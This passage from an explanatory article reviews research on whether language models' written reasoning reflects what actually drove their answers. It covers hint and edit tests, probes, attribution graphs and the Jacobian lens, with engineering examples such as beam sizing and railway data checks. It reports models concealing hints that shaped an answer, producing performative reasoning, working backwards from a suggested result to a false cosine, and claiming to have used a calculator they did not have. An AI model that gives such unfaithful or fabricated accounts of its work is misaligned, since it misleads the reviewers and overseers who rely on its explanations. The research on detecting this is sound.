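These tasks differ in more than difficulty, and the researchers used different kinds of error on them, so they also inserted the same kind of numerical error into easy and hard arithmetic. It led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Making the wrong number more or less extreme had little effect. Errors near the start of the reasoning caused more wrong answers than errors near the end, partly because more steps followed them.

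The 40.9% is probably too high. Two people read a random sample of continuations and found that the inserted error had led to a wrong answer in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with the software's count of 44%. Much of the difference came from correct answers that the software had scored as wrong. But the order of the tasks stayed the same, with 15% on MMLU and 0% on school maths.

How much a model relies on its written steps depends on its training as well as on the difficulty of the task. Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three tasks, followed inserted errors more often, up to 65.5% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 followed them 16.8% of the time on the same tasks, although its normal accuracy there was only 20.2%.

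The significance of an error in the written steps depends on how much the model needed those steps to reach its answer. If the model could have sized a beam without writing anything down, its recommendation may not depend on the deflection it wrote, whether that value is right or wrong. In a long calculation at the limit of the model's ability, a wrong intermediate value is more likely to carry through to the result, so checking the steps is more worthwhile.

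### Sampling more answers

A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model answer the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested whether this also makes the reasoning more faithful, using 100 school maths problems and four models. Each model wrote 1, 5 or 20 solutions per problem. Mehta also asked each model to answer without any reasoning, and counted a solution as faithful if its answer differed from this direct answer.

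With five solutions instead of one, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while its faithfulness score barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.5 became slightly less accurate, but its faithfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. Mehta suggests that generating several solutions made Claude overthink problems it had already solved.

A measurement error is more likely. Each solution gets its own score, so writing more of them should make the average more precise but not raise it. Claude's direct answer matched the reasoned answer 73% of the time with one solution per problem but only 11% with five, although the problems and the direct question were the same. The accuracy figures also look wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 78% with one solution, less than the 86.5% that Jia and Mu report for the much smaller Gemma on problems from the same collection. The limit of 1,024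 tokens per solution or the software that extracted the answers might explain this.

The measure has a weakness, which Mehta partly acknowledges. It counts a correct solution as unfaithful when the model can solve a simple problem without writing anything down, but counts a solution as faithful when the written steps introduce a mistake that changes the answer. The study therefore gives engineers no good reason to think that more samples make any single explanation more faithful, even where voting improves the answer.

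### Why the results disagree

GPT-OSS-120B took part in several of these studies, and its results range from almost completely faithful to not faithful at all.

| Study | Measure | Result for GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Young, *Lie to Me* | Chain of thought acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | 84.9% |
| Young, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* | Final answer contains a keyword for the hint | 0% |
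| Hase and Potts, before their training | Another model detects the influence of a cue from the chain of thought, on logic questions | 12% |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Removing a sentence changes the answer, on film reviews | 0.3% |

Part of the explanation is that these tests measure different properties. A model can openly mention a hint in its chain of thought even if removing any one sentence wouldn't change its answer. It may also take its answer directly from the last line of its reasoning, even though the reasoning omits the remark that shaped it. A single "faithfulness score" for a model therefore means little without a description of the test.

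The choice of hint can greatly affect results even within one kind of test. Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had found 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, for example describing the grading system in plain English where Chen and colleagues had used a snippet of Python code. A model can probably mention a hint more easily when it stands out. The model version and judging criteria may also have differed.

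What counts as an acknowledgement depends on the judge. Young scored the same cases with Claude Sonnet 4 and with software that first searched for typical phrases, then passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.6% with the software. For the professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The phrase search counted any chain of thought that mentioned what the professor believed, even if the text never said that this influenced the answer. The panel received at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, perhaps 1,000 tokens, so it could miss an acknowledgement late in a long one.

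Young considers the ranking stable across the two methods, but some models changed position considerably. Qwen3.5-27B rose from seventh with Claude to first with the software, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third to ninth. Small differences in published scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model.

Jia and Mu found an even larger effect in their edit test. When a model reached the right answer despite an inserted error, a judge had to decide whether the model had ignored the error or corrected it. The share of cases labelled as ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. The share of wrong answers did not change, because it depended only on the final answer and not on a reading of the text.

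In the invented beam test, the same problem would arise with a sentence such as "The IPE 330 you mentioned passes the deflection check," which mentions the preference without saying that it decided the choice. If 15 of the 30 explanations at least mentioned the preference this way, the engineer could report 50% instead of 20%. The engineer should write down the criterion before reading the explanations, and ideally have a colleague judge them separately.

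### Training a model to report its influences

If models often omit what influenced them, developers can try to train them to mention it. Hase and Potts do this with counterfactual simulation training, which turns their criterion for faithfulness into a reward. The reader who has to predict the model's answer to a changed question is a second language model, called the simulator. The training repeats these steps:

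1. Create two versions of a question, one with a cue such as the user's opinion and one without it.
2. Have the model answer both versions.
3. Give the simulator the answer and chain of thought from the version with the cue, and have it predict the answer to the other version.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its chain of thought to state the cue's influence correctly, with up to ten attempts.
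5. Train the model to produce the faithful chains of thought and avoid the unfaithful ones.

Rewriting made the training about five times as efficient as waiting for the model to produce faithful reasoning by itself.

The researchers scored the result with the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator recognised that a cue had changed the answer, and how often it recognised that a cue had not. For example, rates of 80% and 90% give √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85. A model that always attributes the answer to the cue scores zero, because the second rate is then zero.

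The training raised this score for GPT-OSS-120B by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of influential cues, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. On the MMLU questions, the trained Qwen3-235B model scored about 25 points higher than the untrained model did with the best of several prompts asking for faithful reasoning. The improvement also carried over to cues not used in training.

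In one example, a woman ate her husband's doughnut, and the user suggests that this was morally acceptable. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but did not give it as a reason for the answer. After training, the model first concluded that the act was unacceptable, then said it would follow the user's view, and gave the same answer as before. In the beam example, reasoning of this kind would also include the IPE 300, the alternative that the original explanation left out.

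The training worked much less well for cues against an answer. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. This gap is serious for engineering use, because a remark such as "we had trouble with the IPE 300 on the last job" can influence a recommendation as much as a stated preference.

The researchers also tried more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different object. These are closer to engineers' questions about what would happen under another load or span. The simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points on these changes, and on two of the four question sets the improvement came from more predictable answers, not from more informative reasoning. Training on cues did not help with the general changes, and training on the general changes did not help with cues. The trained models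 also lost 1 to 2 points of accuracy on the tasks themselves. The researchers expect further training for correct answers to fix this.

### From multiple-choice questions to engineering tasks

None of these studies used engineering design tasks. MMLU includes electrical engineering, but 300 questions spread evenly over 57 subjects is only about five per subject. Engineers therefore cannot use the published rates to predict how often a system will disclose what influenced its choice of beam size. The test methods are more applicable to engineering than the rates are, but they need some changes.

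Every hint in Young's experiment pointed to a wrong answer, but a remark in a design office more often favours an option that would work, like the IPE 330. The system could acknowledge such remarks less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A test that uses only misleading remarks might therefore overestimate how often the system will acknowledge ordinary preferences.

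Changes in a design are harder to measure than changes in a multiple-choice answer because a design has many parts, and only some of them may change. A remark about keeping costs down might lead the system to assume a lighter floor load without changing the beam size. The tester needs to decide beforehand which values to compare, such as the size, the assumed load and the safety margin, and have the system report each one in a fixed place. Comparing whole designs would show differences in almost every pair, many of them due to sampling.

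The results on task difficulty are harder to apply. Jia and Mu found that answers depend more on the written steps when a task is difficult. Many engineering tasks are difficult for current models, so the steps would be more useful to a reviewer if the same holds for those tasks. However, Jia and Mu tested only small models, and the one with reasoning training behaved differently from the others. A team would have to run an edit test on its own tasks to find out whether the pattern holds.

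Edit tests are easiest to adapt for agents that call engineering software, because the tester can alter a tool result instead of a sentence. Jia and Mu mention that their inserted errors resemble wrong tool outputs, among other situations. In the earlier titanium example, the materials database returned a yield strength of 620 MPa at 400 °C. A tester could change this to 500 MPa and rerun the agent from that point. If the part's strength governs the design, the permissible load should fall. If the load stays the same and the agent doesn't question the new value, the recommendation probably didn't depend on the database result, even if the report cites it.

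## Testing faithfulness by looking inside the model

Hint tests and edit tests can show that a remark changed a recommendation, but not how. Researchers who have a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. Gemma-2-9B, the main model in Jia and Mu's edit tests, has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list, so a single token produces about 150,000 numbers, which nobody can read directly.

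A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one variable from the activations, such as which beam the model will recommend. In an intervention, they change some of the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes. An attribution graph traces which internal features led to an answer and how they influenced each other.

### How a probe works

Suppose a supplier wants to know whether its model has in effect chosen a beam before it writes its comparison of sizes. The supplier records the activations at the end of the prompt for 1,000 past jobs, along with the size the model eventually recommended. The simplest probe then calculates:

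p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the model will recommend an IPE 330. The supplier fits w and b on most of the jobs and tests the probe on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the activations contained information about the final size before the model had written any reasoning.

The prompt contains the span and the load, so the probe may only have learned that long spans need deep beams. The supplier should compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text.

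*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of AI systems that can decline to act, compares a text-only predictor with probes of the model's internal state. A predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The text-only predictor scored 0.631. Probes at 25, 50 and 75% of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, which is not a significant improvement, but the probe at the end scored 0.976.

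The decision therefore seems to have formed late in this case. However, *Why2Speak* warns that activations recorded after the reasoning may simply contain what the model has just written. If a probe finds "deflection" in those activations, that does not show that deflection was the reason before the model began writing.

### Answers available before the reasoning ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when the answer becomes available. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

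- A probe read the activations for all the text so far. (Simple probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance.)
- The researchers made the model answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer.

On MMLU, the probe and the immediate answers were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini could not identify the answer until later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the gap by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose. A value near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became available inside the model.

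| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in such responses performative. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

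Other reasoning did track a change inside the model. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2, then switched at about the point where the model wrote down the difference between the versions. Across the MMLU responses, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred 4.5 times per 100 steps when the probe was not consistently confident, compared with 2.0 when it was. An apparent change of mind in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although it didn't reliably occur close to a shift in the probe.

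Much of the later text was also unnecessary for the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. The saving on GPQA is less clear, because the paper gives 50% in one place and up to 30% in another.

Part of the gap at the start comes from the design of the test. Gemini was given the option to reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer, to discourage it from solving the question itself. The immediate answers are stronger evidence because they are the model's own. They show that an answer was available, but they don't rule out that the remaining text could have changed it.

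The results fit Jia and Mu's finding that small models depend more on their written steps when a task is hard, and extend it to much larger models. Performative reasoning is riskier for an engineer when the text compares options than when it sets out a calculation that anyone can check. A comparison of three beams suggests that the model was still choosing between them, so a reviewer may see less need to look for a fourth.

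### Readable but hard to control

A probe can score well without detecting what it was trained to detect. Jia and Mu inserted errors into Gemma's reasoning and recorded its activations just before, at and just after each error. They trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. The first probe was right 99.9% of the time. But its labels came from a keyword rule and partly reflected which kind of error the researchers had inserted, so the probe could score well by detecting the kind of error rather than how the model would respond. With better labels, the same probe's accuracy fell to 75.0%.

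The best probe for this task reached 75.3% accuracy, about 8 percentage points more than always guessing the most common behaviour, but the labels came largely from another language model. On 198 cases labelled by a person, a probe for ignored errors was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always answering "ignored".

The researchers then tried to change the model's behaviour with the probe. While the model was writing, they added or subtracted multiples of the direction in its activations that the probe associated with following an error. In 11,556 runs this had no detectable effect and did no better than using random directions. When they used eight directions at the strongest setting, the model's behaviour changed in 14 of the 57 cases where it had followed the error.

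The model may not use this information in the form the probe reads, or adding a fixed direction may be too crude a change. Jia and Mu leave both possibilities open. Either way, the probe's accuracy does not show that it found a cause.

Other interventions have had more effect. Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave school maths problems to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They took internal features from a run with a chain of thought and inserted them into a run without one. This raised the probability of the answer in the larger model, so features that accompany written reasoning can contribute to that model's answer. It had no reliable effect in the smaller model.

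### A calculation worked backwards

An attribution graph is meant to reveal steps that nobody has guessed, whereas a probe requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They approximated part of the model with a more readable substitute that has 30 million features. Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a concept, such as Texas. The graph shows which features are active on one prompt and how they influence each other and the answer.

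When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers checked the graph by intervening in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the original model answered Sacramento.

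They used the same method on a chain of thought. The model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, which it cannot do directly. The prompt said that a person had got 4 by hand. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or the division, the model moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the chain of thought led to that answer instead. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model actually used the square root of 64, and suggestions did not change the result.

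A reviewer could have caught the false cosine with only a calculator, which gives 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees. The graph also shows the reason for the error, so the engineer knows where else to look.

The same thing could happen with the beam. Suppose the engineer mentions that a hand calculation gave a deflection of 12 mm for the IPE 330, when the correct figure is 10.2 mm. A model working backwards could reach 12 mm by giving the beam's second moment of area, the I in the deflection formula, as 10,000 cm⁴ instead of 11,770 cm⁴. All the later arithmetic would be correct, so the reviewer would have to check the 10,000 against a table of steel sections to find the error. Leaving the expected result out of the prompt is even simpler.

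In another run, without a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out that their method had missed one. For an agent, the execution log would show that no calculator had run.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. The graphs for these examples cover only a small part of the model's computation. The method also does not explain attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. In the cosine example, it could not show why the model used the suggested answer at all. An engineer would want to know the same thing about the remark on the IPE 330.

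The work is also slow. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to confirm that understanding. At one graph per circuit, the building with 600 circuits would take at least 600 hours, compared with 50 hours to check every cable by hand.

### Words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer

A newer Anthropic method produces something an engineer could read in seconds. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to write. For each layer ℓ, they calculated:

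J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the current activations by J_ℓ and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

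For example, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

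The lens can also show a word that has no effect on the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked it to do. When they swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage. Finding "330" inside a model would similarly not show whether the remark decided the beam size.

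A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked how many characters were in a line or asked a question whose answer depended on that count.

When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens words at each position across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while MMLU scores hardly changed. Performance on school maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps. The researchers attribute this to the written steps replacing what the model would otherwise have to hold internally. This explanation supports METR's view of the chain of thought as a scratchpad.

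The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a serious restriction for engineering because terms such as "voltage drop" and "IPE 330" probably need several. Swaps also worked less well for number words than for countries. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several and do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring a model.

### Having the model describe itself

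Testing faithfulness would be easier if a model could report what is going on inside it. Gurnee and colleagues tested a limited version of this by telling a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, inserting a concept such as lightning, and asking what it detected. In most trials it named the right concept. This shows that a model can report some of its internal contents. Listing the causes of a decision is harder, because some of them may never take a form the model can put into words.

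In the same study, the researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in tasks where nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens during those tasks, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

Training a model's explanations can therefore change its behaviour as well as the explanations. A model trained to explain how it compared all the available beam sizes might also start comparing them, but nobody has shown this for design work, and the researchers do not yet know how widely the effect applies.

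Training a model to describe its own computation accurately also requires a correct description to compare with the model's. Hase and Potts avoided needing one by rewarding explanations that predicted how the answer would change. Probes and interventions could supply descriptions of the internal steps, but only for the parts of the computation where they work.

### What suppliers and engineers can do today

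A supplier that runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B can apply these methods, but an engineer who uses a commercial model through a website or an API cannot, because they receive only text. Reading the Jacobian lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and the website Neuronpedia offers readouts for open models. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. A supplier would have to repeat its tests after changing models, because a probe trained on one model's activations may not work on another's.

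A supplier could, for instance, train a probe to flag recommendations that an engineer's preference had changed. A hint test on past jobs would provide the training labels. Most of the flags might still be false alarms. Suppose preferences change 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and the probe catches 86% of these but also flags 14% of the others. It then flags 43 recommendations correctly and 133 wrongly, so only about a quarter of the flags are right. (These figures are invented.)

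When the engineer already suspects that a particular remark influenced the recommendation, running the job again without it takes less work than a probe and is more direct. The internal methods are more useful when nobody knows what to suspect. If the lens showed a supplier's name on a job where the engineer had not mentioned one, the team could add an instruction to ignore brands, run the job several times and see whether the component changed.

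None of these methods can certify that the stated reasons for a particular recommendation are the real ones. The studies used multiple-choice questions, short calculations and single facts, while a design job may involve hours of tool calls and dozens of files. A wrong value in one file can determine the result even if nothing is wrong inside the model.

A search that finds no problem is also only weak evidence that none exists, because Lindsey and colleagues say their methods could easily miss one. Even if a supplier reports that it found no hidden influence on the choice of the IPE 330, the engineer still has to check whether an IPE 300 would be adequate.

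## Recommendations whose calculations engineers can re-run

Some systems make an option such as the IPE 300 easy to check by using verified engineering software to compute the results. The language model only reads the documents, plans the work and writes code. Anyone with the saved files can then rerun the calculation with the same or different values.

### Separating planning from computation

For the 6-metre beam, such a system would save four things for the engineer to inspect.

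| Saved item | For the beam | What the engineer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Calculate the deflection of the IPE 270, 300 and 330, then take the lightest that passes | Whether any size or limit is missing |
| Inputs | Span 6 m, load 15 kN/m, limit 16.7 mm | Whether they match the drawings and the project's rules |
| Code | A script that calls a deflection function for each size | Whether the function suits a beam that rests freely on two supports |
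| Results | 20.8, 14.4 and 10.2 mm | Whether a second run or a hand calculation agrees |

Running the same script on the same inputs shows only that the result is reproducible. If the load should have been 25 kN per metre, the second run repeats the mistake. Changing an input is more informative. At 25 kN per metre even the IPE 330 fails, so an engineer who is unsure of the load learns how much the result depends on it. An independent check, using a hand calculation or a different program, goes further.

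Asking the agent to repeat the whole job differs from re-running its calculation, because sampling can lead to a different plan and different code. The organisation therefore has to keep the final script, input files, settings and software versions as well as the prompt.

An early version of this design comes from Argonne National Laboratory. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected GPT-4 to a diagnostic program for a test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The program compares sensor readings with physical models of the equipment. When operators added a false 10 °C to the reading of one temperature sensor, the program identified that sensor. GPT-4 only explained the diagnosis, using the program's list of equations that no longer balanced. An operator could check the explanation against that list without knowing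 how GPT-4 had produced it.

The design has since become common in civil engineering. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 earlier systems, 14 of which run code or engineering software.

Giving more of the work to fixed code can greatly improve the results. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground storage of carbon dioxide. Without help, the model wrote 5 out of 20 files in a valid format. With documentation and examples, all 20 were valid, but none led to an acceptable simulation, because the starting conditions or the well controls did not meet the request. All 20 attempts succeeded once fixed rules also corrected the files' structure and calculated the starting conditions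 and well controls. The test covered only two flow problems, and the researchers had already written the rules for both, so it doesn't show how well the system would handle a problem without such rules.

### The DUCTILE experiment

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tried the design, which they call DUCTILE, at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish manufacturer of jet engine components that employs the first author. The task was part of a strength analysis of a turbine rear structure. The engine manufacturer, which supplies the loads on this component, had sent new ones because a neighbouring component had changed. The geometry, the finite element mesh and the analysis methods stayed the same. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, had to turn the new loads into input files for the analysis by following GKN's written procedure and using its load-processing program.

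The new loads came with four changes that would have caused trouble for a conventional script.

| Change | Consequence if nobody deals with it |
|---|---|
| File format: YAML instead of JSON | The program can't read the file |
| Node names: "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard" | The finite element run fails later |
| Units: imperial instead of SI | Silent error |
| Correction: multiply all forces in the x direction by 1.04 | Silent error |

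A silent error lets the analysis finish and give a plausible but wrong result. As a made-up example, suppose the file lists a force of 10,000 pounds-force in the x direction. The correct input is 10,000 × 4.448 × 1.04, or about 46,260 newtons. Leaving out the unit conversion would give 10,400 newtons, less than a quarter of the correct value, and leaving out the 1.04 would give 44,480 newtons. An experienced engineer might well notice that 10,400 is wrong, but 44,480 looks just as reasonable as the correct value.

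*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes silent errors in simulations of molecules. If the user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds and the agent sets 1, the simulation only takes longer, but if the agent sets 3, the results are wrong and nothing crashes. The paper concludes that people can catch silent errors only by inspecting the script. This conclusion is too strong for the engine loads, because comparing them with the previous delivery would probably expose a missing unit conversion. The comparison would be much less likely to expose a missing 4%, because the loads had changed anyway.

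Two GKN engineers did the task with the agent. Engineer 1, who had used agents before, began by asking for a plan. The agent read the task description, the written procedure and the files from the previous analysis. It identified all four changes and proposed a seven-step plan that dealt with each of them. After Engineer 1 approved the plan, the agent read the documentation of the load-processing program, wrote a script and ran it. This produced input files for six load cases, a summary of the governing loads and a comparison with the previous analysis. Engineer 1 inspected the script and the files after the agent had finished.

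Engineer 2 had no experience with agents and asked for one step at a time. The agent read the inputs, then processed a single load case, and Engineer 2 checked each result before asking for the next step. Engineer 2 learned the task and the program along the way and ended up with the same files as Engineer 1.

The plan gave Engineer 1 a chance to catch a silent error before any calculation had run. If the plan had left out the 1.04, Engineer 1 could have found the omission by comparing the plan with the task description. But the agent made no such mistake with either engineer, so the experiment doesn't show whether their ways of supervising would have caught one.

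The researchers then ran the agent ten times on the same task without changing anything between runs. A run passed if its load values matched a reference and its script handled all four changes. A program compared the values, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the scripts. All ten runs passed. A company expert reviewed the judge's assessments and agreed with every one, so using the same model as both agent and judge matters little here.

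The choice of reference matters more. The agent had produced both the ten results and the reference they were compared with, which was Engineer 1's output. A company expert had checked that output independently, but if the expert missed an error, the agent could have repeated it in all ten runs and still passed. The runs are good evidence that the agent can reproduce an approved result on this one scenario, but they provide little evidence about other scenarios.

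The agent also relied on knowledge in the documents. The task description stated the 1.04 correction factor, so the agent only had to apply it. Experienced engineers at GKN had been carrying out some steps that were missing from the written procedure, and these had to be added during development. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues accept that the approach does not apply where such knowledge exists only in people's heads. They also limit their claims to text and data, which excludes tasks such as creating geometry or a mesh.

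### Constraints for an optimiser

Processing loads follows a set procedure, but choosing components means searching among many possible designs. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) had GPT-5.5 draft a constraint model instead of choosing the components itself. A constraint model lists formulas that a design must satisfy and objectives that it should meet as well as possible. A designer revised the list, and an optimiser searched the parts catalogues for the best combinations. The paper applies this method to a small quadcopter, with over 77 billion possible combinations, and a line-following wheeled robot, with over 21 trillion.

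An engineer can read and dispute each formula separately. In the quadcopter model, one formula limits the propeller's diameter to 90% of the distance between neighbouring motors. Another requires at least ten minutes of flight:

0.8 × battery energy / (hover power + 5 W) ≥ 600 s

The 0.8 means that the quadcopter can use only 80% of the energy listed for the battery.

For comparison, GPT-5.5 picked components directly from the same catalogues, without the constraint model or the optimiser. For each robot, it produced five designs for lowest cost, five for highest speed and five for largest payload. Under the finalised model for each robot, 23 of the 30 designs broke at least one constraint. The other 7 used components with missing data, such as motors with no listed continuous power, so the researchers could not tell whether they were feasible.

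Some of the 30 might still work, because the finalised model has debatable assumptions of its own. An expert had written a separate constraint model for the line-following robot without seeing the one that GPT-5.5 helped to write. The researchers tested the best designs from each model under the other. Of the expert model's 69 designs, 29 were feasible under the GPT-assisted model, and another 6 lacked data. Of the GPT-assisted model's 34 designs, 7 were feasible under the expert model.

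The largest source of disagreement was battery endurance. The GPT-assisted model allowed for losses and for energy that the robot can't use, whereas the expert counted all the energy listed for the battery. For example, a robot that draws 50 W from a 10 Wh battery runs for 12 minutes if all the energy is usable but only 9.6 minutes if 80% is, so it would meet a ten-minute requirement only under the first assumption. Engineers couldn't settle this by re-running the calculations, since both are correct, but they could by running a discharge test on the battery.

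Optimisers also tend to push designs to the edge of what the constraints allow, so a small change in one assumption can rule out many of those designs. Wilhelm and colleagues treat neither model as the truth. Strict assumptions may explain part of the zero-out-of-30 result, but probably not all of it. For the line-following robot, 42% of the expert model's designs were feasible under the GPT-assisted model, compared with none of the 15 that GPT-5.5 chose directly.

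The designer's revisions to the model of the line-following robot also changed the results. They added drag at the rear contact point, made the constants more cautious and updated the model based on observations of physical robots. An early version had produced 43 best designs. Under the final version, 19 of them broke a constraint, and the optimiser found better alternatives to the other 24. The optimiser guarantees only that, under the model as written, its designs satisfy the constraints and the catalogues contain nothing better.

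### A formal solver for railway data

In the railway case, a solver checks data against written rules. The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on trackside data such as speed limits, gradients and the positions of balises, which are transponders on the track. In 2019, a French high-speed train running under ETCS took a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. Investigators recommended explicitly using verification, testing and formal proof when assessing how such data is validated.

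In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe a pipeline at their company, CLEARSY. Claude drafts rules from the ETCS specifications, along with the code that reads the track data. A solver then tests the data against the rules, and engineers review both the drafts and the results. One rule requires two balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver tests every pair in each group and reports either that the rule holds or which pair violates it.

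The researchers ran 42 rules on a test track with deliberate errors. The data satisfied 28 rules and violated 7, and each violation matched a deliberate error. For the remaining 7 rules, the solver returned "NONE" because they applied to nothing on the track. A rule on the maximum length of a loop, for example, checks nothing if the track has no loops, but an engineer could easily mistake "NONE" for a pass.

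A missing rule is a more serious gap. The researchers catalogued 147 rules from the specifications, of which only 43 can be tested with the track data the pipeline uses. They had formalised 22 of those 43, or 15% of the 147, so the solver cannot report violations of the other 125. The pipeline has 60 further rules based on engineering practice and the internal consistency of the data, but these cover different requirements.

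A wrong rule can be worse than a missing one because it gives false reassurance. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so the minimum of 5 metres between balises must be written as 500. Some early drafts of the distance rules contained unconverted values. A rule that used 5 would accept balises 5 centimetres apart, and the solver would correctly report that the data satisfied the rule. Only someone who compared the rule with the specification, or tested it on a pair known to be too close, would find the mistake.

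The check also depends on the program that converts the track data into the solver's format. The solver is certified for use on the most safety-critical railway software, but the converter, which CLEARSY developed with Claude Code under human review, is not. If the converter dropped a balise, the solver would check the track without it.

Lecomte and Germain document one case in which the tools rejected Claude's work. Claude had written a track scenario for CLEARSY's railway simulator, which would not load it because the scenario lacked the required digital fingerprints. The rejection is weak evidence for the pipeline, since the simulator would have loaded a scenario with the right fingerprints and a wrong speed limit. The results of the human review would be more informative, but they are due in a later paper.

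They also suggest logging every proposal from the language model with the solver's verdict. The log is planned for a future version in which signalling engineers could request changes in ordinary language. A reviewer could then see which proposals the solver had rejected before the data was final. For an accepted proposal, the reviewer would still need to know which rules had applied to it.

### The right calculation for the wrong problem

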